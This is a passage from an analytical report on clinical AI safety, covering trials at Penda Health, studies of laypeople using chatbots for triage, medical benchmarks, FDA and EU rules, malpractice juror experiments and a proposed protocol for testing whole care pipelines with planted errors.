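*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward about changing it. Checking each section as the clinician finished it gave the advice a better chance of being followed. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check, which produced a cycle of inappropriate pop-ups and alert fatigue. The green tick also helped, because without it clinicians waited in case a warning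 was coming.

Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to the tool. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. During the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Going by the published figures, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

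Switching the tool on was not enough to produce these gains. In the first month, diagnostic errors were only 6% lower and treatment errors 4% lower, and both differences could be due to chance. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the AI's last check of at least one section still gave a red alert. At first, this was 35–40% both for clinicians with access to the tool and for those without, for whom the AI ran without showing its alerts. Many clinicians with access were evidently missing or disregarding the alerts.

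Penda then appointed respected colleagues to coach the others, discussed real cases in which an alert had helped, and told clinicians how their left-in-red rates compared with their peers'. It also taught them to write their notes before the patient moved on. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Coaching probably explains much of the drop, but Penda had also made the software faster, so we can't separate the two effects.

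The physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the AI's last check of the treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The signal was informative, but a clinician who took green to mean "correct" would often be wrong.

The study also assessed care from the written record, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

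A later randomised trial at Penda mainly tested how AI Consult affected patients' outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,691 enrolled patients and counts treatment failures within 14 days, such as a missed diagnosis or unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back. The rate was 2.2% with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

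The trial therefore did not show that patients did better. It was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it did not rule out a modest benefit. Expert reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's records more highly, but clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so these ratings are weak evidence of better patient outcomes.

Some benefits may be too rare to show up in such a trial, and rare harms would be just as hard to detect. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician who credits AI Consult with making her refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. One case can't establish how often this happens.

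The trial's experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. In 72% of cases, the experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified. Because most of the advice was sound, the main problem was probably that clinicians relied on it too little.

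The trial added no incentives to follow the alerts, so more coaching might help. But clinicians can lower the left-in-red rate by following an alert even when it is wrong. A clinic that coaches staff to reduce this rate should also check how often they follow the 4% of alerts that are unsafe.

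## What happens when a patient uses the AI with no clinician in between?

At Penda Health, a clinician examined the patient, wrote the notes that the AI checked, and decided what to do about its alerts. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms at home have to do all of this themselves. They choose which symptoms to mention and read the answer alone. Nobody reviews their decision unless they later see a professional, which they may never do if the chatbot wrongly reassures them.

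*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% (about 13% of all US adults) said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. OpenAI says more than 40 million people consult ChatGPT about health each day, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

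### An experiment with members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots helped 1,298 UK adults decide what to do about an illness. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants imagined being the patient in one or two of them. They then chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

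Three groups used a chatbot, running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the health service's own. Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The control group's figures come from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
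|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | About 43% |

The chatbot users were significantly worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition, and no better or worse at choosing care. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The second column matters more for safety than the fall from 95% to 35% in the first, because someone who goes to hospital without knowing what is wrong can still get treatment. The models were not very good on that measure to begin with, so a user who passed on every detail and followed the advice would still often have chosen the wrong level of care. The first column may also overstate the models' accuracy relative to the participants', because one correct condition was enough to score. A longer list has more chances of including one, and participants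 named only 1.33 conditions on average.

The control group could also read the health service's website, which made it a demanding comparison. People without such a good source might gain more from a chatbot.

### Where the conversations failed

In conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. At most 34.5% of participants then included one in their answers. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points between the full-scenario test and the conversations, and by at least another 34 between the conversations and the participants' answers.

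Missing information explains much of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 participants had left important details out of their first message. Only seven of them added more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could usefully answer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's vague worry and a usable clinical question. Doctors close this gap by asking questions, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

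*How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) found that the chatbots were polite but seldom asked targeted questions at the right time. Two experts rated 12 of the conversations using a scale for assessing how medical school applicants talk to patients. In one conversation, a user with months of severe abdominal pain learned that vomiting twice a week was a cause for concern, then asked whether it was urgent. The chatbot answered that it could find no relevant information. The user asked again and got the same response, followed by some facts about a vomiting disorder. Amelung and colleagues chose long conversations, so they may have found more bad ones than a random sample would contain.

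Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with what users left out. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Another chatbot recommended Australia's emergency number to someone in Britain.

The second loss happened when participants chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their answers, 38.7% were correct. Picking suggestions at random would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI had seemed pretty confident.

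*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) attributes the gap between models and their users to the difficulty of providing context, and argues for chatbots that ask for it. Such chatbots would probably help, but Bean and colleagues' figures suggest that at least as much goes wrong after the chatbot has mentioned the right condition. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition slightly more often than the other two models, yet its users named the fewest. These small differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that better suggestions alone would solve the problem.

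None of the participants was actually ill. A person with a real headache can notice how it changes, can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, and has a stronger reason to get the answer right than a payment of £2.25. But real patients may also be frightened or in pain, and it is hard to say which of these effects would be larger.

### Can another AI play the patient?

Recruiting hundreds of people for every new model is slow and expensive, so developers often have one language model play the patient while another gives the advice. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment this way, with GPT-4o as the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, both much higher than the rates for real people.

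Simulated patients also failed to show which scenarios real people would find hard, so a developer couldn't correct their scores by subtracting a fixed amount. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than another for choice of care, real people scored only two or three points higher on average. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' scores. These estimates are imprecise because each comes from ten scenarios, but even the upper ends of their ranges are well short of a one-for-one match. Simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care.

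Exam questions were also a poor substitute for testing with real users. On some topics, a model answered more than 80% of medical licensing questions correctly, but fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found a similar problem outside medicine. It compared 451 real people with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, which made the AI agents look more successful than they were with people. A simulated patient who cooperates fully is a poor test of whether a chatbot can get the facts from someone who doesn't know what to mention. Simulation is still an inexpensive way to find failures. Dangerous advice even to an ideal patient reveals an important failure, but good advice to that patient is much weaker evidence of safety.

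### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature of its chatbot, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test, begun two days later, of how urgently it advised people to seek care. The test used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex, and compared the answers with three physicians' judgements.

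The tool under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending that the patient see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department immediately. It also recommended unnecessary care for 64.8% of the patients who could have stayed at home, usually a scheduled appointment and never an emergency visit.

The 51.6% is 33 of 64 answers, and all 64 concerned either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the tool under-triaged in none of its 128 answers. Combining the two sets gives a rate of 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the tool fails in real emergencies, because the rate depends heavily on which illnesses the researchers include.

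The asthma answers are still worrying. In one, the tool correctly identified a rising carbon dioxide level as an early warning sign, then discounted it partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In the skin cancer experiment, fluent explanations made lay people more likely to follow wrong diagnoses, and a patient at home may find the asthma explanation just as convincing.

The test also exposed a fault in the interface. ChatGPT shows a banner with a crisis helpline to some users who mention suicide. For one patient, who had a specific method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case without laboratory results but in none of the 16 that included normal results, even though those results had no bearing on the patient's danger.

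### Did the prompt cause the failures?

The researchers' prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that health conversations in ChatGPT don't typically go this way, and called the results misleading. The company also told Medical Economics that it built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions.

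Ramaswamy and colleagues expect real users to do worse because they leave out symptoms and misapply advice. Their results only partly support this. Removing test results from the cases lowered overall accuracy from 77.9% to 54.6%, but under-triage of emergencies was less common without them (46.9%, compared with 56.2%), though this difference could be due to chance.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same 60 cases and varied the format. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergency cases behind the 51.6% figure.

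| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, as in the original test | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

An earlier version of the paper argued that natural wording fixed the models' poor performance. The revised version no longer makes that general claim, because natural wording with a free-text answer produced the highest rate of under-triage. But every free-text answer that counted as a failure recommended care within 48 hours, and many had conditions attached. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically advised the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take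 them. The scoring reduced this to "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample considered such advice safe, and disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department.

This is a convincing argument against treating 51.6% as a stable measure of danger, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test that product because OpenAI didn't offer it in their region. Conditional advice also leaves part of the decision to the patient, who has to own a meter, take the reading, understand it and then go to the hospital. Bean and colleagues' participants struggled to use much simpler advice. Even if a physician judges the text safe, only a test with patients can show whether they would follow it safely.

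OpenAI's point about follow-up questions is reasonable too, but allowing conversation doesn't guarantee that patients will choose the right care. Bean's participants could exchange as many messages as they liked, and most still chose the wrong care. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose giving models scripted replies to their questions before scoring the final advice. That would test the AI more fairly, but it wouldn't measure the patient's understanding.

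### A chatbot in the patient portal

A chatbot inside a hospital's patient portal can read test results directly, so patients don't have to copy them out or remember them. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) describes how patients at UC San Diego used a test version of Epic's portal in the summer of 2025 to ask a GPT-4.1 chatbot about their own results. The 131 patients who completed a survey gave the chatbot an average usability score of 81 out of 100, and 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again.

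The study can't show whether the answers were right, because the team reviewed some at the start but did not log the rest or check them systematically. Patients' approval is weak evidence of accuracy, given that most of the physicians in the experiment on draft replies trusted drafts whose errors they had missed. The volunteers were also 60 years old on average, and 82% had a college degree.

Even with the record available, patients had to know what to ask. One patient, whose pathology report listed several polyps, asked how worried to be. Tai-Seale and colleagues comment that the patient could have used guidance on asking better questions, and that one polyp, though benign, needed continued monitoring because of its size.

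Epic has since begun testing the chatbot in thousands of conversations with AI-generated patients who differ in age and literacy. Another AI grades the answers, and people periodically audit the grades. This is far more thorough than the checks in the pilot, and the varied patients may be more realistic than Bean's. But Epic would have to compare them with real patients to find out, because an AI patient may understand an explanation that would confuse a real one.

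### Newer models and missing evidence

Bean's participants used models from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer models on questions about breathing problems. On the high-risk questions, GPT-5.5 under-triaged in 8% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. This test also involved no real users. Newer models may be better at asking questions and explaining their advice, which could help users more than extra medical knowledge would. But published tests of models released in 2026 still seem to leave out real users.

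A much larger trial may provide evidence on slightly older models. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people to compare an AI chatbot with ordinary internet searches. It finished in July 2025, but its results do not appear to be public yet.

The main studies cover different parts of the chain, and none follows a patient to the end of it:

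| Study | Who described the problem | Checked the AI's answers | Checked the user's decision | Followed what the user did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Members of the public, from written scenarios | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Clinicians | Yes | No | No |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Clinicians, with some cases reworded by an AI | Yes | No | No |
| Tai-Seale and colleagues | Patients, about their own results | Not systematically | No | No |

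The gap in the last column also appears in the wider literature. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a scoping review, found that studies of whether people follow chatbots' advice relied largely on their stated intentions. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent Across Two Generations* draws on 116,890 real sessions with Symptomate, a public symptom checker that offers either a fixed questionnaire or a chat with a language model. These sessions are far closer to ordinary use than any written scenario, but they also record only what users said they would do next. To learn whether users did it and whether they got better, someone would have to contact them afterwards, as Penda did with its patients.

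## What do today's tests and rules leave out?

Most safety tests of medical AI measure how often a model is wrong, and some measure how often people accept its mistakes. Very few check whether a pharmacist, nurse or second doctor later catches those mistakes. The rules rely on a clinician to review the AI's output but don't require anyone to measure how many errors that review catches.

The table shows which steps between a wrong output and a harmed patient each kind of test usually covers.

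| Kind of test | The model errs | The error reaches a user | The user accepts it | Nobody catches it later | The patient comes to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Yes | No | No | No | At best, experts estimate the possible harm |
| Model red teaming | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Experiment with users | Researchers often supply the error | Usually on a simplified screen | Yes | No | No |
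| Usability validation | No | Yes | Only if testers include wrong outputs | Rarely | No |

Leapfrog's test of drug orders runs on a hospital's own software, which makes it more realistic than a benchmark, but the test ends once a warning appears.

### A benchmark that scores harm

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring key, and many medical benchmarks resemble exams. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They chose 100 cases from ten specialties and changed details to hide the patients' identities. For each case they listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and three physicians rated every action from 1 (taking it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An error counted as severe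 only if all three physicians agreed.

The main score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose good care requires one action whose omission would be a severe error, two whose omission would be moderate and four whose omission would be mild. Together they are worth 24 + 16 + 4 = 44 points. An answer that omits only the severe item includes six of the seven actions but earns 20 points for completeness, or 45%. An answer that omits only the four mild ones earns 40 points, or 91%.

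In the mid-2026 version of the study, Wu and colleagues report results for 20 language models and four clinical tools that search the medical literature before answering. Following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Even the worst system was therefore safer than doing nothing, but its rate of potential severe harm was still two thirds as high.

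More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and the research on AI drafts suggests that these may also be among the errors clinicians are least likely to catch.

The true share of omissions may be lower. An AI grader compared each answer with the list of actions, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions also involved counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The percentages describe these 100 difficult cases and don't measure how often patients are injured in clinics.

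The results also depended on how the testers reached the model. They sent most questions through software connections but typed some into several products by hand, as a doctor would. Every product tested both ways scored lower when the questions were typed by hand. The two rounds took place weeks apart, so updates may explain part of the difference. Instructions to be thorough improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse. Every model also did worse when the researchers added details that should not have changed the advice. A hospital therefore can't assume that a published score applies to the product its staff use.

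### What happened when doctors used the advice

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 physicians, mostly in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six of the benchmark's cases, two without AI, two with access to a GPT-5.4 chatbot and two with any resource they liked. Their plans scored modestly higher when they could use AI, but many AI systems scored higher alone.

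Only 72 of the 101 physicians sent the chatbot any messages, and those who did sent an average of 1.8 per case. They often left its good recommendations out of their plans. If they had added everything it recommended, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' own plans or the chatbot's answers.

This is good evidence of underreliance, but not a good reason to accept everything an AI recommends. The combined plans did well because most of GPT-5.4's advice was sound. The study included no planted errors, so it can't show how many dangerous recommendations the physicians would have caught. Even a benchmark with a user study can therefore miss the most important failure here, which is a physician following dangerous advice.

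A second AI might catch some of what a tired doctor misses. In the benchmark, having a model review another model's answer beat having it review its own by an average of 2.6 percentage points. Wu and colleagues suggest that different models make partly different mistakes. The gain depended on having a strong model do the final review, and a badly chosen team could do worse than one model alone.

Studies of AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task themselves, have the same gap. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies of medical agents and found that most relied on public benchmarks, simulations, old records or small panels of experts. Researchers examined safety and effects on clinical work less consistently. This is a growing problem because an agent can build several steps on an early mistake before anyone sees the result.

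### Red teaming beyond the model

Red teamers could also examine the screen and the workflow, but in AI they seldom do. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that red teaming has narrowed from questioning a whole plan to finding flaws in models. They propose testing at two levels. The "micro" level is the familiar attack on the model. The "macro" level covers all seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

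At the inception stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI. At the design stage, it would ask how people might rely on the system too much, how the system shows uncertainty, and what happens when it makes an error. The team would include both engineers and people who know the work.

Some of the failures described earlier would have been fairly easy to find this way, without access to the model or the code. A receptionist could have asked what Annie does if someone interrupts a reviewer halfway through a correction. A nurse in Pittsburgh could have asked how to order drugs for a child who hasn't arrived yet.

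However, Majumdar and colleagues offer no experiment showing that their framework finds more dangerous faults than model testing does. The framework also produces a long list of questions, but a hospital can't tell from the list which problems to fix first. Someone still has to measure how often users run into each one. Model red teaming is a reasonable first step because it is repeatable and takes little effort, since a tester can send thousands of prompts overnight.

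### Tests with people

In 2024, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues proposed "human interaction evaluations", which measure what happens when people use a language model. The tester chooses a possible harm, describes who will use the model and for what, and then decides what to measure. Overreliance was one of their examples. The experiments with wrong advice described earlier fit this approach, though many predate the name.

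The US standards agency NIST launched a related programme in 2024 called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). It has three levels:

- Model testing checks whether the system does what its developers intended.
- Red teaming looks for ways to make it fail.
- Field testing examines what happens when people use it under more ordinary conditions.

Testing the same application at all three levels could show whether a flaw that experts can provoke also affects ordinary users. It could also identify systems that withstand expert attacks but, like the chatbots in Bean's study, work badly for their intended users.

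ARIA's pilot used everyday tasks such as meal planning, which have little in common with work on a hospital ward. A test with one person and one chatbot also ends once that person makes a decision. In a hospital, the decision then passes to other staff, who may catch a mistake in it or may treat it as settled.

### Usability tests for medical devices

Manufacturers of infusion pumps and similar equipment already test for human error. The main references are the FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors and an international standard, IEC 62366-1. Manufacturers identify the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as entering a dose, then try early designs with users and fix the parts that confuse them. In a final validation test, people who resemble the intended users carry out those tasks under realistic conditions. Observers record mistakes and near misses, then ask the participants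 what went wrong.

The standard defines a "use error" as an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect. The term does not imply that the user is at fault. If several nurses enter 10 when they mean 1.0, the manufacturer should examine the keypad before considering retraining the nurses.

Of the current methods, usability testing comes closest to testing a whole pipeline, but it can easily miss automation bias. Suppose software proposes the wrong diagnosis, and a doctor reads it correctly and clicks "accept". She has used the software as its designers planned. A usability test that shows only correct outputs wouldn't create this situation. A separate study of the model's accuracy would count the wrong diagnosis as an error, but may not involve a doctor. The software could do well in both tests without anyone finding out how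 often doctors accept its errors.

A manufacturer could fix this by including wrong outputs in the validation test, but the usual sample would still be small. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users. That is enough to find many design flaws, because a flaw that affects one user in ten has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 people. But 15 people are too few to estimate how often clinicians accept wrong advice. If five of them accepted a wrong answer, the true rate could be from about 12% to 62%. Participants may also be using the product for the first time, so they wouldn't have become complacent after months of good advice.

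The FDA has begun to adapt these methods to AI. Its draft guidance from January 2025 covers interface design, validation testing and risks that arise in use (Henry and Forton, 2026, *FDA's human factors expectations AI-enabled software functions*). Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency plans to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year and draft advice on generative AI.

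### Software that the FDA does not treat as a device

Much decision support software can avoid these tests because US law doesn't class it as a medical device. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, Congress created the exemption in 2016, and the FDA revised its interpretation on 6 January 2026. The agency reissued the document on 29 January, according to Innolitics. Software is exempt only if it meets four conditions:

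1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace of an electrocardiogram.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

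The FDA recommends that developers meet the last condition by explaining in plain language how the software works, what data it uses and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected patient data. The agency warns against overloading clinicians with information and advises putting the most relevant details first.

This is sensible advice, but it concerns what clinicians can check, and they may not check it. The FDA says only that developers "may need" usability testing in some cases. A product could meet the condition with a clear explanation that hardly anyone reads, or one that makes wrong answers more convincing, as the written explanations did for lay people looking at skin images.

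Software intended for urgent decisions cannot be exempt, because the FDA thinks clinicians would probably have too little time to review the basis for a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the revision moved this rule from the third condition to the fourth without changing the overall approach. The agency still hasn't defined "time-critical".

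The rule makes sense, but clinicians also run short of time when the patient's condition isn't urgent. A doctor with 15 patients to see may have three minutes for a discharge summary. If the danger comes from having too little time to check, a heavy workload can create it just as a medical emergency can.

The boundary also depends heavily on the kind of data the software uses. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a proposed diagnosis, if it meets the other conditions. If the same software also analyses the image, it is a device. A doctor could see the same sentence on screen in both cases and be just as likely to accept it.

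This boundary is defensible because a doctor can look up a test result or a guideline, but can't easily retrace how a model interpreted a scan. Reviewing every simple reminder would also take a lot of work for little benefit. But the exemption can also cover drug interaction warnings and patient summaries such as discharge papers, and human review of both has well-documented problems. A hospital that buys exempt software can't assume that a regulator has examined how its staff will use it.

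Software that gives recommendations to patients is a device, but the FDA refers developers to older policies, under which it does not enforce device rules for some products. Covington lists patient-facing tools among the subjects the revision leaves open. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess generative AI devices before they go on sale and monitor them afterwards, so its approach may change.

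### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

By contrast, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, since even the doctors trained to question AI in Qazi's trial followed its wrong advice. A developer who responded to Article 14 with a training slide about this bias might change very little.

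The requirement for effective oversight is more promising. A regulator could read it as a demand for evidence that overseers catch errors, or could accept a visible override button as enough. Much will depend on the official technical standards, because the law presumes that a system built to them complies. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

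The EU postponed the rules in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the standards were missing. High-risk systems in listed areas such as employment must now comply from 2 December 2027. For AI in medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than before, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

Taylor Wessing describes a proposal to move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, would not apply directly. The final compromise rejected this, but the question may return, so hospitals would be unwise to wait for Article 14 before testing their own systems. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a separate bill to simplify the device rules, would also amend the AI Act's list of regulated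 products. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will vote on the simplification in December 2026.

### What jurors think of a doctor who overrules an AI

Fear of a lawsuit may influence doctors more than either set of rules. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University presented mock jurors with two malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

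Jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed than if the AI had missed it too. When the AI had flagged it, 72.9% sided with the patient in the bleeding case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Bettelheim doesn't give the rates for when the AI also missed the problem, so readers can't tell from the article how large the effect was.

Jurors have some reason to think this way. A warning gives a doctor a reason to look again, and ignoring a good warning is worse than never receiving one. But the jurors knew that the AI had been right, and the radiologist had to decide without knowing that. In a made-up example, an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist thinks are normal, and five of them show a bleed. A radiologist who dismisses all 100 flags may face five lawsuits. Ordering further tests for all 100 patients would find the five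 bleeds but put 95 people through needless tests, which are much less likely to lead to lawsuits.

For brain bleeds, that trade-off could be worthwhile. It could do more harm than good if the condition is rarely dangerous or the follow-up test carries real risks. Either way, the legal pressure leads doctors to accept more of the AI's alarms but doesn't help them tell true alarms from false ones. Bernstein worries that this pressure will lead to defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans and examinations mainly to protect themselves.

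Jurors are more sympathetic to a radiologist who misses the same cancer as the AI than to one who overrules a correct alarm. Doctors therefore have less legal reason to search carefully where the AI flags nothing, and the British screening readers did worst on the cancers the AI missed.

Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. This gives hospitals another reason to measure how often their systems raise false alarms. A doctor who can show that 95 of every 100 similar flags were wrong has a better defence than one who can only say that AI makes mistakes. Bernstein's team also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk, but busy doctors may not have time to do so.

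These are still simulations. Bettelheim notes that courts have set few precedents for AI in fields like radiology, and a real jury would hear days of testimony and argue about it. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the percentages are a poor guide to what would happen at trial.

Who gets blamed may matter even more for design. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. But the doctor usually has the least control over where an alert appears, what the default button does or how many drafts arrive in an hour. If vendors and hospitals expect the doctor to take the blame, they have less financial reason to fix those things.

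The American Medical Association wants new laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Moving some of the liability to vendors would give them a stronger reason to make errors easy to catch. Complete immunity for doctors would be riskier, because it would remove one of their reasons to check. A better rule might hold doctors responsible for errors they had a realistic chance of noticing, and vendors and hospitals responsible for designs that made errors hard to notice. Courts could apply that rule more fairly if someone had measured how often competent doctors miss the same error on the same screen.

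## How would one red-team the whole pipeline?

A full test would put known errors into an AI tool's output, let the usual staff work with it, and follow each error until someone corrects it or it reaches a patient. The protocol has seven steps:

1. Map every step from the patient's data to the action taken.
2. Build a catalogue of the model's real errors and grade them by severity.
3. Plant some of those errors in the working interface.
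4. Recruit the kind of people who will use the tool, give them a realistic workload, and don't tell them which cases are wrong.
5. Change one element of the design at a time.
6. Record where each error stopped.
7. Fix what failed, then retest against limits chosen beforehand.

Hospitals, manufacturers and researchers already do most of these things separately, but very few follow a planted error past its first reader. A launch requirement that sets a maximum pass-through rate (the share of planted errors that nobody corrects) seems to have no precedent in clinical AI. Both steps are proposals, and nobody has yet shown that the whole protocol prevents harm.

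One could test a discharge-summary tool with a fictional patient whose problem comes from a real case in *Medication not given*, a report by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). In that case, an 87-year-old man took apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that makes blood less likely to clot), to reduce his risk of a stroke. Hospital doctors paused it because of his nosebleeds and kept it on hold while he waited for a delayed chest procedure. He went ten days without it, and nobody restarted it after the procedure as intended. Two days later he had a stroke, and he later died. The prescribing software clearly showed that the drug was on hold but never prompted anyone to review it.

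In the test version, the patient recovers and his doctors want him to restart apixaban the evening he goes home. The AI's draft summary accurately describes his nosebleeds, the infection and the procedure, but doesn't mention apixaban.

### Mapping the steps

| Step | How the apixaban could go missing |
|---|---|
| Staff list the patient's usual medicines on admission | Nobody lists it |
| A doctor pauses it | The doctor doesn't record when to restart it |
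| The software collects notes for the model | It leaves out the note with the restart plan |
| The model writes a draft | It omits the drug |
| A doctor edits and signs the draft | The doctor doesn't notice |
| A pharmacist prepares medicines to take home | The pharmacist works from the summary alone |
| The hospital sends the summary to the family doctor (GP) | It arrives late or not at all |
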